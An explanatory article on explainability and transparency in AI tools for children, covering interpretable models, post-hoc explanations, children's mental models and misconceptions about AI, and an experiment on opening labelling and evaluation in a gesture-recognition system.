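# Explainability and Transparency in Educational AI Tools for Children

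## What do explainability and transparency mean in an AI tool for children?

Explainable and transparent AI tools for children are designed to let a child find out how they work, why they gave a particular result, or who made them and from what material. Some of these tools teach children about AI. Others use AI to teach another subject, such as mathematics, and explain their own recommendations. Research on both kinds draws on computing education, where teachers have argued since the 1970s about how much of a machine's workings a beginner should see, and on explainable AI, the branch of computer science that looks for ways to explain what complicated systems do.

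Nearly half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used an AI chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), although the most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13. The institute is part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, which surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17. Use rose from 36% among 9-year-olds to 55% among 11-year-olds and 73% by age 13, but these figures don't measure how well children understand the tools.

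### A classifier for two toys

Google's Teachable Machine is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. Anyone with a webcam can use this website to build an image recogniser without writing a program. Suppose a nine-year-old wants one that can tell a teddy bear from a plastic dinosaur.

The child first creates two categories and types a name for each, "bear" and "dinosaur". These names are the labels. The child then holds the bear up to the camera, turns it around, and records fifty pictures under the first label, then does the same with the dinosaur under the second. The hundred labelled pictures are the training data, the examples from which the tool will make a model. A model is the part of the system that turns an input, here a picture, into an output, here an answer. When the child presses the button to start training, the program runs through the pictures many times, compares the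 model's answers with the labels, and gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model to bring its answers closer to the labels. When the adjusting stops, the model is finished. A model that sorts inputs into named categories is a classifier.

After training, the child holds up a toy, and the screen shows a confidence score for each category, perhaps 92% for "bear" and 8% for "dinosaur". The numbers inside the model don't change during use, so showing it a hundred more bears would not improve it unless the child added those pictures to the training data and trained it again.

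A confidence score shows how strongly the classifier favours one category over its others, and it can be high even when the answer is wrong. If the child holds up a shoe, the classifier still has to divide 100% between "bear" and "dinosaur", its only categories, and it may well give "bear" 95%.

Wrong answers also come from features. A feature is any property of the input that can count towards the answer, such as colour, outline or texture. The tool isn't told which features matter. If the bear always sat on a red sofa and the dinosaur on a white table, redness separates the training pictures as well as fur does, and the classifier may work well until someone puts the bear on the table. *Teaching Machine Learning in K–12 Computing Education* (Tedre, Toivonen and colleagues, 2021), a review of 63 publications on teaching the subject in schools, describes such models as brittle, meaning that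 a small change in the surroundings can make them nearly useless. Children in one project learned this when they trained a mood recogniser and then tried it in front of a different background. Another group designed an app to tell whether a speaker was a boy or a girl, and it was unreliable because boys and girls of primary school age sound much alike.

In an ordinary program written as a list of rules, a person can fix a mistake by finding the faulty rule and rewriting it. The toy classifier has no written rule about sofas, so the child has to change the training data by photographing both toys in both places, then train it again.

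### Having one without the other

Transparency is the extent to which a tool's parts, data, makers and purposes are open to inspection. Explainability is how far someone can explain what the tool does in terms its user understands. The two often go together, but the toy classifier could easily have either without the other.

In the most transparent version possible, the child can scroll through all hundred pictures, read the program, print out every number in the trained model, and look up who made the tool and who paid for it. This information may still not help the child work out why the bear came out as a dinosaur. Tedre and colleagues point out that a person can examine the numbers in a trained neural network (the kind of model behind most image recognition) and still learn nothing about what the network does or how. In that sense, the model remains a black box, a system whose workings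 are hidden from its user, even when all its contents are visible.

Another version shows one sentence under each answer, such as "Dinosaur, mainly because of the green area on the left." A nine-year-old can understand that and act on it by moving the green cushion out of the picture and trying again. This version is fairly explainable, but it could still hide everything else, including the training pictures, the company behind it and what happens to the webcam images. The child also cannot independently check whether the sentence is true.

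Even the ordinary version is less open than it looks, because engineers have already trained a network on a very large collection of pictures. That network turns each webcam image into features, and the child's hundred pictures train only the last step. A child who has inspected all hundred has seen a small fraction of the data behind the answer.

Specialists do not use the words "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" consistently. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, note that the literature often treats them as interchangeable. They define transparency as disclosing a system's technical properties, and explainability as a wider aim that also includes giving the reasons behind its decisions. After publication, they added two footnotes correcting their own use of the terms. They had presented one source's definition of interpretability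 as a definition of explainability, and had labelled a classification by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton with the wrong one of those two words.

The purely technical sense of transparency is too narrow for children's tools. A family may care more about who made a talking toy, and why, than about its learning algorithm. Dixon, Hsi and Oh similarly argue in *From Unblackboxing to Deblackboxing* that opening up a technology for young learners has to go beyond its technical and computational parts. UNICEF's *Guidance on AI and children* combines transparency, explainability and accountability in a single requirement.

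### Simple models and explanations added afterwards

A designer who wants children to be able to explain a classifier's answers can choose a model simple enough to follow directly, such as a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions. In a tree that sorts toys, the first question could be "Is the toy furry?" If it is, the answer is a bear. If not, the next question is "Does it have a tail?" If it does, the answer is a dinosaur. A child can trace the branches with a finger to see what led to any answer.

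The nearest-neighbour method also lets a child see on paper everything that goes into an answer. The child measures the height and weight of ten toys and marks each one as a dot on squared paper, brown for bears and green for dinosaurs. To classify a new toy, the child marks its position, finds the closest dot and gives the toy the same label.

Whyte, Cheung and colleagues (2026) class both methods as explainable by design in *Mapping data literacy trajectories in K-12 education*, a Raspberry Pi Foundation-led review of 84 school studies. They also include linear regression, which predicts one quantity from others by fitting a straight line. Lipton's classification, as Kieser and colleagues present it, divides this quality into three parts. A person can go through every step from input to output (simulatability), each component makes sense by itself (decomposability), and the procedure that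 produced the model is understandable (algorithmic transparency). The toy examples on squared paper meet all three conditions.

A webcam picture does not fit on squared paper. A small colour image, 224 pixels wide and 224 high, consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel needs one number for red, one for green and one for blue. Whyte and colleagues observe that explainability can fall as the number of dimensions rises, simply because people cannot inspect or reason over so many components at once. With a model of this sort the designer has to add an explanation afterwards, and there are several ways to make one:

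- The program changes parts of the input and records what happens to the output. If covering the dinosaur's head brings its score down from 92% to 55%, the head counted for a lot. A heat map, a coloured overlay on the picture, is a common way of showing such results.
- The program looks for the smallest change that would have produced a different answer. This is one form of what-if explanation: with a white table behind it, the same toy would have come out as "bear".
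- The program fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour on pictures very similar to the one in question, and presents the simple model as a local stand-in.

This kind of explanation comes from a procedure separate from the model, so it can leave things out or mislead. A decision tree avoids this problem because the tree is both the model and the explanation. An engineer can test whether an added explanation matches the model, but a nine-year-old usually cannot.

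Kieser and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which simple models are easy to explain but predict relatively poorly, while complex models predict better but are harder to explain. The toy example is limited in this way, since a chart of heights and weights cannot recognise anything held up to a camera.

The line between transparent and less transparent models is not fixed. Whyte and colleagues list the nearest-neighbour method among the transparent models in their framework, but one of the studies they reviewed calls it a black box, and they themselves treat it as a step towards less transparent models when describing lesson sequences. Both descriptions can be right, because the method is transparent with two measurements per toy but not with thousands of features per picture. The transparency of a children's tool therefore depends less on the algorithm's name than on how many features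 the model uses and what the child gets to see of them.

Models also differ in where they come from. A teacher can write a decision tree by hand, or an algorithm can derive one from examples, and the tree is equally readable either way. Whyte and colleagues sort school activities by both the model's origin and its readability, and most studies kept to one category. In 36 of the 84, pupils worked only with transparent models or analyses based on data. In 20 they worked only with opaque models, and in one only with readable rules. In nine more, pupils went straight from readable rules to opaque models. In only two did they work with readable rules, transparent data-based methods and an opaque system. About two thirds of the activities were for pupils aged 12 to 18 and under a third for those aged 3 to 11, so there is least research on the youngest children.

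### Teaching about AI and teaching with it

The toy classifier is a tool for teaching how AI works. Tedre and colleagues trace such attempts back to the 1970s, but most AI projects in schools have instead aimed to support learning in general, study it, or help run the school. A child needs different things explained depending on the tool's purpose.

The toy classifier is meant to teach the child how it works. The child should learn roughly how examples turn into a model and why the sofa mattered. A wrong answer is welcome because it gives the child something to investigate.

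Many mathematics programs that set exercises on fractions keep what Kieser and colleagues call a learner model, which is a record of one pupil with estimates of the pupil's knowledge, skills and progress, and sometimes preferences. Such a program works in two loops. If a ten-year-old adds one half and one third and types two fifths, the inner loop responds within the exercise, perhaps with a hint about common denominators. The outer loop uses the result to lower the program's estimate of how well the pupil adds fractions, and then chooses an easier exercise.

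This pupil would benefit from knowing why this exercise came up, what the program has on record about them, and what would change it. An account of how training adjusts the numbers in a model would be of little use. Errors also do more harm here: a bear mistaken for a dinosaur is funny, but a wrong estimate in a learner model can keep a capable child on easy work for weeks without anyone noticing. Kieser and colleagues, following the writer Brian Christian, want students to be able to see and modify their learner models, so that they can object if the record is wrong. However, every explanation takes the pupil's attention away from fractions, a distraction that hardly arises when AI is itself the subject.

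### From the glass box to design considerations

People proposed showing learners the inside of a program long before these tools existed. In *The Computer "Glass Box"*, Peelle (1977) proposed giving students, from elementary school upwards, programs of about ten lines that they could read, run, predict and alter. A glass box is a system whose workings the user can watch. Peelle's first example was a multiplication drill that picked two random numbers and asked for their product. Peelle wanted children to see how such a program worked and eventually take control of it, whereas ordinary teaching software hid the program and used it to steer them.

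du Boulay, O'Shea and Monk (1981), in *The black box inside the glass box*, gave the idea a more careful form. Beginners, they argued, know very little about the machine they are supposed to control, and the real machine is far too complicated to show them. A teacher should therefore present a notional machine, an idealised computer that does just what the programming language implies. It should be simple, with a small number of parts that interact in easily understood ways. It should also be visible, which means that the learner has some method of viewing selected parts and processes in action. Their term for a running account of those processes, in words or pictures on the learner's own terminal, was "commentary". The word "selected" is important, because even this glass box showed only part of what went on inside.

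The work grew out of lessons in Logo, a programming language for children, in Edinburgh in the late 1970s. du Boulay later helped to write its history in Fincher, Jeuring and colleagues (2020), *Notional Machines in Computing Education*. Learners typed on teletypes that printed on rolls of paper, and their programs ran on a computer in the basement, so they could not see it working. To make up for this, the manual had drawings of a worker whose ears took in values, whose mouth gave out results and whose hands carried out commands. du Boulay taught trainee primary teachers and O'Shea taught children from a local school, in both cases to improve their mathematics. The researchers were not trying to compare notional machines with other ways of teaching, but they found that Logo was harder than expected for some children and some trainees, and that programming often distracted the trainees from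 the mathematics. Designers of learning software face the same difficulty when they add explanations, which can be hard to follow or distract children from the subject.

A learner can pause a conventional program at any step and look at the value of every variable, but a trained network offers nothing comparable. Tedre and colleagues describe this as a change in which parts of the system are hidden. All educational software hides something, they argue, and the choice of what to hide determines what children can explore and what they will not learn. The easier a tool is for beginners, the more of the mechanism it has to hide. Teachable Machine, for example, exposes the data and the results but hides the learning algorithm.

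*What is AI Literacy?* (Long and Magerko, 2020) turns this line of thought into advice for designers of AI tools. It defines AI literacy as the competencies a person needs to evaluate AI critically, communicate and work with it, and use it at home, online and at work. The paper lists 17 of these competencies and 15 design considerations, three of which directly concern how open a tool should be.

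The first, "Explainability", recommends visualisations, simulations, interactive demonstrations and explanations of how a system reaches its decisions. Long and Magerko cite research in which a system typically seemed more intelligent if it said it had picked something because the user would enjoy it than if it gave a percentage of similarity to earlier choices. A friendly explanation can therefore lead a child to overestimate a system's intelligence, so the wording needs care.

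"Promote Transparency" means not only eliminating black-boxed functions but also disclosing the designers' intentions, funding and data sources. For the toy classifier, that would include a note about the large picture collection behind it.

"Unveil Gradually" is meant to prevent overload. Designers can let users choose which components to inspect, explain only a few at a time, or provide support that fades as the user learns. A gradual version of the toy classifier might begin with pictures and labels, add confidence scores once the child has trained a working model, and leave features for a later session. This seems to conflict with the advice to eliminate black boxes, unless that advice is read as requiring the tool to explain everything eventually rather than all at once.

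The evidence for these ideas was modest. Long and Magerko carried out a scoping review, a broad survey suited to a young field, and ran no experiment. They reviewed 150 documents, 44 of which were "grey literature" that had not been peer reviewed. Their main search found only 18 papers and 8 projects on teaching AI to people without a technical background. They kept an idea if it fitted their definition of AI literacy, had support from numerous sources and looked useful to designers and educators. Many of the considerations apply to adults as much as to children. Long and Magerko offered the whole list as initial guidelines, called for more empirical research and warned that people who lack technical knowledge can misunderstand even a transparent technology.

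The advice on how much to reveal rests on two sources. For the claim that too many exposed components overwhelm users, Long and Magerko cite *Beyond Black Boxes* (Resnick, Berg and Eisenberg, 2000), a set of case studies in which students designed and built their own scientific instruments. It argues for restoring transparency to instruments that electronics had made opaque, but case studies of this kind cannot establish how many parts of an AI system a child can take in. For the claim that too few exposed components inhibit learning, Long and Magerko cite a 2019 study by Tom Hitron and colleagues, which tested with children what happens when a learning system's black boxes are uncovered.

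## What do children believe about AI before anyone explains it?

Children have ideas about AI long before they see a tool's explanation, and they use those ideas to interpret it. Suppose the toy classifier displays "Trained on 100 pictures". A child who imagines that the program looks through the pictures for the closest match will take this as confirmation. A child who thinks of the computer as a small mind will picture it studying. Neither child will learn from the message that the finished model no longer needs the pictures.

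A mental model is a person's own idea of how something works, which they use to explain and predict it. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner write in *Impact of a Data-driven Teaching Approach on 9th Graders Conceptual Understanding* (2026) that researchers who study learning agree old ideas limit how people understand new ones, but disagree about how the old ideas are organized. Stella Vosniadou holds that children start with broad intuitive theories and refine them gradually. Andrea diSessa thinks they have many small pieces of knowledge, and that the situation determines which ones they use. If Vosniadou is right, a designer can look for one mistaken theory to correct, but if diSessa is right, a child may explain a toy classifier correctly and still fall back on an older idea when the subject is a chatbot.

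### Three explanations of how AI solves a puzzle

*Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues, University of Washington, 2025) examines how children think AI reasons. Children don't use the word "reasoning" as adults do, so the researchers gave them puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019 as a test for AI. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, squares directly above or below a dark blue square turn orange. The puzzles need no school knowledge, and children can explain their ideas by pointing.

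The researchers began with eight children aged 7 to 14 who belonged to a university design group. In a 90-minute session the children tried 12 puzzles while adults asked whether AI could solve them, and how. Then the children designed puzzles that would be easy for them but hard for AI:

- A 7-year-old boy asked for a circle made of square pixels, because he expected AI to insist on a perfectly round one.
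- A 9-year-old girl asked how to start a relationship and offered four answers, including "fight" and "get to know each other".
- An 8-year-old boy wrote a riddle about getting out of a box with only a baseball bat. The answer was to miss the ball three times, since a batter who does that is "out".
- A 14-year-old girl drew a zombie, a witch, a unicorn and a ghost, and asked for the odd one out.

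The researchers inferred from these puzzles that the children expected AI to be bad at familiar ideas in unfamiliar forms, social and emotional matters, non-literal language, and concepts or categories.

The session also suggested three mental models of AI reasoning, which the team looked for in a larger field study. At a university open day, 106 children in grades 3 to 8 (roughly ages 8 to 14) worked on at least two puzzles each, with hints if they got stuck. They then wrote whether they thought AI could solve such puzzles and, if so, how.

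The researchers classified 34 children (32%) under the inherent model, the belief that AI can reason simply because it is AI. One fourth-grade girl wrote, "Because they are robots." Others pointed to AI's speed or said they had seen it do tenth-grade calculus.

In the deductive model, AI applies rules or knowledge it already has. A third-grade girl wrote that AI can solve the puzzles because "they are coded to be able to". This group also had 34 children.

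The largest group, 38 children (36%), held the inductive model, in which AI finds patterns in data and uses them on new cases. One sixth-grade boy wrote, "if it gets enough data to train, then it can learn".

The inherent model became less common with each grade and disappeared after grade 6, while the inductive model became more common and was the leading one by grade 7. A chi-square test found a significant, moderate association between grade and model (p < .001). The trend is plausible, but the sample included only two third-graders and eight eighth-graders. Half of the test's 18 cells (six grades by three models) had expected counts below five, where the test becomes unreliable. The kinds of AI the children had used made no significant difference, which surprised the researchers, who had expected chatbots to matter.

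Two researchers coded all the answers independently and settled their disagreements in two meetings. They reported agreement of 0.84 on Cronbach's alpha, a statistic more often used to check whether the items of a questionnaire belong together. The categories are rather broad. "Deductive" includes children who thought programmers had supplied the ability and others who thought AI looked up the answers online, which is not really deduction. "Inductive" comes closest to how machine learning works, but it includes the answer that AI "gets better over time", which may well reflect a mistaken belief that models keep learning while people use them. The children came from one region and had chosen to visit a booth at a science and technology event, so they may have known more than most.

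### Common misconceptions about machine learning

Research on older pupils describes the mistakes in more detail. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner list six common misconceptions, most of them from an earlier study, *Identifying Secondary School Students' Misconceptions about Machine Learning* (2024). For that study, Marx, Witt and Leonhardt interviewed five secondary pupils about facial recognition and ChatGPT. The study had a separate entry for the belief that users train the model, which the later list includes under the belief that the model keeps learning. The later list also adds "more data is always better" from other people's research. Five interviews can show that a belief exists but not how many pupils hold it.

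Some of the clearest examples come from *Exploring Students' Preinstructional Mental Models of Machine Learning* (Marx, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2023), a preliminary report on interviews with eight German pupils. Six were in grade 8 (about 13 or 14 years old), one in grade 5 and one in grade 3.

The first misconception is that people have programmed all of a model's behaviour. One of the eight pupils thought that developers had given ChatGPT handwritten grammar rules and a starting vocabulary. Developers write the training procedure and choose the model's structure, but they don't write the numbers inside the model.

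Most of the eight also believed that the system stores its training data and looks things up in it. They thought a phone would recognise a face by comparing it with all the faces in its training data. A trained model usually works without those examples, but the belief has some basis. The nearest-neighbour method on squared paper works this way, and a phone that unlocks by face does keep a numerical record of its owner's face.

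Pupils often take AI results to be exact. The 9-year-old in Seattle who designed the relationship puzzle said that AI could solve puzzles "because it knows everything". A child who believes this has no reason to doubt a classifier that labels a shoe a bear with 95% confidence. Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner trace the belief in exact results partly to ordinary programming, where a correct program gives the same correct result every time.

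The belief that a model keeps learning in use is harder to judge, because some systems do remember. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school pupils (about 11 to 14 years old) played a game where they had to spot a chatbot among the players. One wondered whether it improved between games, and another was surprised that it remembered things from the day before. A system can carry notes from one session to the next while the model stays the same. For example, the puzzle-solving agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) save confirmed rules to files for later use, but are not trained on the test games. A pupil who notices that a chatbot remembers is therefore right, but this doesn't mean that the conversation has retrained it.

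Questionnaires can blur this distinction too. *Ask Me Anything* (2025) asked 40 children in grades 1, 6 and 7 (roughly 6 to 13 years old) to choose from descriptions of a chatbot. The most popular, with 24 votes, was a smart computer program that learns from questions and answers. The study treats this choice as a possible sign that a child understands basic machine learning, but a child who thinks that every conversation trains the chatbot would choose the same description.

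Some pupils think a model finds its own training data. The pupil who imagined handwritten grammar rules thought ChatGPT had then searched the internet by itself for new words. In fact, developers choose the training data or decide what an automatic collector should gather. Many chatbots can now search the web while they answer, so the mistake is understandable, but these searches don't train the model.

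The last belief is that more data always makes a better model, but a thousand more pictures of the bear on its red sofa would not help the toy classifier.

Marx, Leonhardt and Bergner see two main sources for pupils' ideas about AI. Some come from thinking of AI as a kind of person, who naturally keeps learning. Others come from what pupils know about ordinary programs, in which people write the rules and the results are exact. Teaching changes some of these beliefs much more easily than others.

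### What children write when nobody gives them a hint

Mertala and Fagerlund (2023), in *Finnish 5th and 6th graders' misconceptions about Artificial Intelligence*, criticise an earlier study for asking pupils how one could teach a computer, because the question implies that computers can be taught and so can give children that idea. They put five open questions, including what artificial intelligence means and how it works, to 195 pupils from ten classes, whom they describe as 12- and 13-year-olds.

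The answers contained three kinds of misconception. The most common, held by 35 pupils (18%), was that AI is like a human being. One pupil wrote that it can have "its own emotions and personalities". Another 12 (6%) thought that people install the knowledge or intelligence in a machine beforehand. Ten others (5%) didn't think of AI as technology. One of them thought it meant that "one remembers things", and others thought it meant pretending to know something.

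The Finnish language may have contributed to some of these answers. In *tekoäly*, the word for AI, *teko* can mean "act" as well as "artificial", and *tietokone*, the word for computer, literally means "knowledge machine". A designer who translates a children's tool may therefore have to address misconceptions that the original did not cause.

Most of the pupils fell into none of the three groups. Some gave reasonable descriptions, and 32 said they couldn't explain what AI means or how it works. Only 18% rated their knowledge as good, so Mertala and Fagerlund judge the misconceptions to be mostly superficial. *Finnish 5th and 6th grade students' pre-instructional conceptions of artificial intelligence* (Mertala, Fagerlund and Calderon, 2022), a companion paper on the same pupils, reports that hardly any of them mentioned the role of data in training.

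That survey took place in spring 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but a later one also found that many children had no clear idea of AI. For *What Do Children Think About AI?*, Kasinidou, Kleanthous and Otterbacher (2026) questioned 233 pupils aged 9 to 12 in Cyprus between November 2023 and April 2024. Although 58% had heard of AI, only 42% said they knew what it was. Asked for a definition, 68 children wrote that they didn't know, 50 mentioned robots and 11 described something that thinks or acts like a human. Shown pictures of eight systems, 199 children picked the robot as an example of AI and 172 the chatbot, but 42 also picked a landline phone. Only seven of the 180 schools invited took part, so the percentages may not hold for Cyprus as a whole, but they suggest that a tool for this age group should start by saying what AI is, because many children will have no existing idea of it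 to correct.

### Feelings and intentions

Younger children are more likely to think a machine has a mind. Dangol and colleagues report in their review of earlier research that children aged 3 and 4 tend to attribute emotions or intentions to systems that respond to them. Children aged 6 to 10 are better at recognising what a system can do, but often judge its intelligence by its speed or by how it interacts with them.

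Children's beliefs also depend on the type of machine. In Teresa Flanagan's survey of about 127 children aged 4 to 11, the children attributed more human-like thoughts and emotions to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa than to the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. This comparison doesn't establish that most of them thought Alexa had feelings. Griffin Dietz and colleagues found that children aged 3 to 8 did not consistently distinguish between the minds of people and those of conversational AI. Eliza Kosoy and colleagues, however, found that children aged 5 to 12 saw generative AI, which produces text or images, more as a tool than as something capable of human emotions.

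Age alone doesn't explain these differences. Some of the Finnish pupils still described AI as a life form at 12 or 13, whereas the younger children in Seattle often thought AI would fail at puzzles about people because it lacked human experience. Only three of the 106 children mentioned robots when they explained AI's reasoning. Dangol and colleagues suggest that the abstract puzzles may have led the children to think about AI more abstractly, or that chatbots without bodies may be changing what children imagine.

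Designers also contribute to the confusion. Mertala and Fagerlund give the example of Apple's Siri, which, when asked if it is a robot, may answer with a joke that virtual assistants have feelings too. An adult will probably recognize the joke, but a 4-year-old may believe it. This example doesn't show whether it helps to tell children outright that a robot has no feelings.

### Lessons that go out of date

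Many of the children in the Seattle design session underestimated AI. Two of them, aged 8 and 9, insisted that it couldn't use Google, although some models could already search the web. Dangol and colleagues point out that lessons can cause such mistakes, because a correct statement about what AI cannot do may soon be false. But if teachers constantly update their lessons, they and their pupils may struggle to keep up.

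AI programs have improved quickly on the ARC puzzles used in the Seattle study. Two people who tried private tasks from the original set scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on a competition based on the puzzles. OpenAI's o3 model had reached 87.5% on the original test by December 2024, before the study came out. The organisers then introduced a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the winning program scored 24% in 2025. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

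A third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for that model in September 2026. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with a special test set-up. The set-up can change scores greatly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how an older model's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A worksheet that used these puzzles to show children the limits of AI would have needed rewriting several times in two years. The children's own puzzles no longer show those limits either, since a current chatbot can choose a sensible way to start a relationship and explain the baseball pun.

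It helps to separate children's beliefs about what AI can do from their beliefs about how it does it. A fifth-grader who wrote that AI can solve the puzzles because it is "really smart" was right about its ability but didn't explain how it works. A 14-year-old who thought AI would struggle to find the odd one out underestimated its ability, but her reason, that it lacks the life experience people have, was sensible. The worksheet in the field study asked about both at once. Some children answered "how?" with evidence that AI is capable, such as its speed, and the researchers classified these answers under the inherent model. Part of the change between grades may therefore only reflect that older children were better at answering a question about mechanism.

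Facts about how AI models work stay true longer than facts about what they can do. Training still adjusts a model's numbers, and ordinary use still does not change them. But explanations of training need some updating, because developers now also train reasoning models by rewarding successful solutions, and neither "people programmed it" nor "it copied patterns from examples" describes this well. Dangol and colleagues suggest, but did not test, lessons with a stable core and replaceable modules, and activities in which pupils compare older systems, such as the rule-based chatbot ELIZA, with current ones. A children's tool would apply the same division by explaining how the model works in its built-in text and letting children find out what the current model can do by trying it.

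## Which parts of a learning system should be opened first?

The designer of a tool that explains its model has to choose which part of the system to show first, and whether to show the rest later or leave it out. If the designer hides everything, children guess that the system works by handwritten rules, a stored pile of pictures or a small mind. In *Can Children Understand Machine Learning Concepts?*, Hitron, Orlev and colleagues (2019) warn that such ideas are hard to correct once formed, but also that seeing too many processes at once may overwhelm beginners and leave them learning less. Their study, which Long and Magerko cite for the danger of showing too little, compared children who saw different parts of the same system.

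### Four parts of a learning system

The toy classifier uses supervised learning, in which a program builds a model from examples that someone has labelled. Hitron and colleagues divide this process into four parts: labelling data, extracting features, choosing a model and evaluating it.

If labelling is open, the child collects the pictures, decides which category each belongs to and deletes the bad ones. The child can then see that there are fifty bears but only three dinosaurs, or that every bear is sitting on the sofa. Hitron and colleagues want children to discover that the model needs enough examples, that the examples have to vary, and that there should be negative examples, which don't belong to the category. For the toy classifier, these could be pictures of shoes and cushions under a third label, "neither".

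If feature extraction is open, the child might see each picture turned into a short list of measurements, such as how tall and how brown the toy is, and could remove one to see whether the answers get worse. This is hard to show accurately in Teachable Machine, because many of the features from its ready-made network don't correspond to anything a child could name.

Choosing a model means trying different kinds of model, with different settings, and keeping the one that works best. A child could sort the same ten toys with a decision tree and with the nearest-neighbour method, then look at the toys that the two methods sort differently.

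Evaluation means testing the finished model on new examples. For instance, a child holds up a toy that wasn't in the training pictures and checks the model's answer. Nearly every tool opens this part, if only because a classifier has to show its answers to be useful.

The boundaries between these parts are partly a matter of taste. *Introducing Children to Machine Learning Concepts Through Hands-on Experience* (Hitron, Erel and colleagues, 2018), a pilot from the year before, listed six parts, with the tuning of settings and real-world use as separate items. In both studies, the researchers opened labelling and evaluation and hid the rest because earlier work on tools for novices suggested that these two were the easiest to understand. They did not test whether children could cope with the others.

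### Training a stick to recognise gestures

Gest, the system in the 2019 experiment, consists of a plastic stick with movement sensors, a laptop and a simple screen. A child waves the stick, labels the recording, and presses a button to train the model. The child then makes new gestures while the screen shows how the system classifies them, and can press a button to return to labelling.

The researchers chose the two hidden parts, the sensor readings and the model, in advance. The stick has three kinds of sensor, each measuring in three directions, producing nine streams of numbers. After trying many combinations, they kept only the readings of how fast the stick was turning. For the model they used dynamic time warping, which compares two recordings while allowing for differences in speed, so a slow circle can match a quick one. This method always assigns a movement to one of the available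 categories, just as the toy classifier labels a shoe as either a bear or a dinosaur. If a child gives it only examples of circles, it will therefore label every other movement a circle.

Thirty children aged 10 to 13 took part, 20 boys and 10 girls, with an average age of 11.6. The researchers recruited them at an event for Scratch, a programming language for children, and through personal acquaintances. All of them said they weren't familiar with machine learning or AI. There were three groups:

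- The full group labelled gestures and evaluated the result, and could go back and forth as often as they liked.
- The labelling-only group recorded and labelled gestures but never saw how well the stick recognised them.
- The evaluation-only group tested a stick that the researchers had already trained to recognise a circle, a square and no movement.

The full group worked through three tasks of increasing difficulty. First they trained the stick to recognise "no movement", which also required examples of movement for comparison. Then they trained it to recognise a circle, which took several circles and some gestures that weren't circles. Last, they trained it to recognise both a circle and a square, and they needed different kinds of each. The researchers didn't explain these requirements, but they had prepared some sentences for children who got stuck, such as "The device knows only what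 you trained it to know."

Before and after the activity, each child tried a stick that the researchers had trained to recognise a tennis stroke, and explained how it worked. The stroke was a forehand in one test and a backhand in the other. The child also explained an everyday system, either a smart speaker that recognises family members' voices or a self-driving car that recognises obstacles. The researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 3, with one point for each of the labelling ideas it included. The table shows how many children mentioned each idea before and after the activity.

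| Test and idea | Labelling and evaluation | Labelling only | Evaluation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis: enough examples | 1 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 1 |
| Tennis: varied examples | 0 → 6 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 |
| Tennis: negative examples | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Everyday: enough examples | 3 → 6 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Everyday: varied examples | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Everyday: negative examples | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

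Hitron and colleagues don't state the group sizes, but their percentages imply that the full group had ten children. If so, that group's average score rose from 0.1 to 1.6 on the tennis test and from 0.3 to 1.4 on the everyday test. The other two groups' scores hardly changed.

To check whether this could be chance, the researchers tested for an interaction, meaning a difference between the groups in how much they changed from before to after. They found one on both tests, with F(2,27) = 16.19 for tennis and F(2,27) = 8.46 for the everyday systems. In follow-up comparisons, they found an improvement only in the full group and no difference between the other two.

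The statistical analysis has some minor flaws. In the tennis follow-ups, for example, the larger of two test statistics has the larger p-value, which cannot be right. The analysis also assumes that scores vary about equally within each group, but everyone in the labelling-only group scored zero on both tennis tests. The difference is still clear without precise statistics, because one group rose from 1 point to 16 while another stayed at zero.

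The gains were also smaller than they first appear. When asked how they would explain the activity to a friend, all the children in the full group mentioned all three labelling ideas. Minutes later, with the same stick and a tennis stroke, only three mentioned negative examples. The children knew what they had done themselves but didn't always assume that somebody else had done it too.

At the end, the researchers asked the full group how they would use machine learning in their own lives, and 80% gave at least one suitable idea. One child wanted something to recognise and count swimming strokes, and another thought a supermarket till could recognise broccoli without a barcode. A child who wanted a device to detect an empty bird bowl by its weight had described something an ordinary sensor could do. Half the group could also name a situation where machine learning shouldn't be used. The researchers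 didn't ask the other groups these questions, so the answers can't be compared between groups.

### Did the children need both parts?

Hitron and colleagues conclude that children need to alternate between labelling and evaluation, and that hiding too many parts may be as bad as hiding all of them. The evidence for this is much stronger for one of the groups that saw only some of the parts than for the other.

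The labelling-only children recorded gestures and sorted them into categories, which was the work the score covered, but almost none of them mentioned any of the three ideas afterwards. This is probably because nothing ever went wrong for them. A child who records three small circles and stops can't find out that three weren't enough, or that the stick won't recognise a big circle. Opening the data to children without showing them its effects seems to teach them very little.

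The children in the evaluation-only group never labelled anything, but the researchers scored them only on ideas about labelling. Their low scores show that watching a finished model doesn't reveal how someone trained it. The children may still have learned that the stick sometimes gets a sloppy square wrong, or that it names one of its categories whatever they do with it, but the scoring didn't count either. To find out whether these children learned anything, the researchers would have needed to ask about errors and about when to trust the stick.

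The full group had other advantages. It did two activities while the others did one, so it probably spent longer with the stick. Some of its children may also have heard the prepared hints, one of which nearly gives away the answer by saying that the device knows only what the child trained it to know. The researchers let the other two groups do the full activity after the experiment, which was fair to the children but ruled out comparing the three groups again some weeks later.

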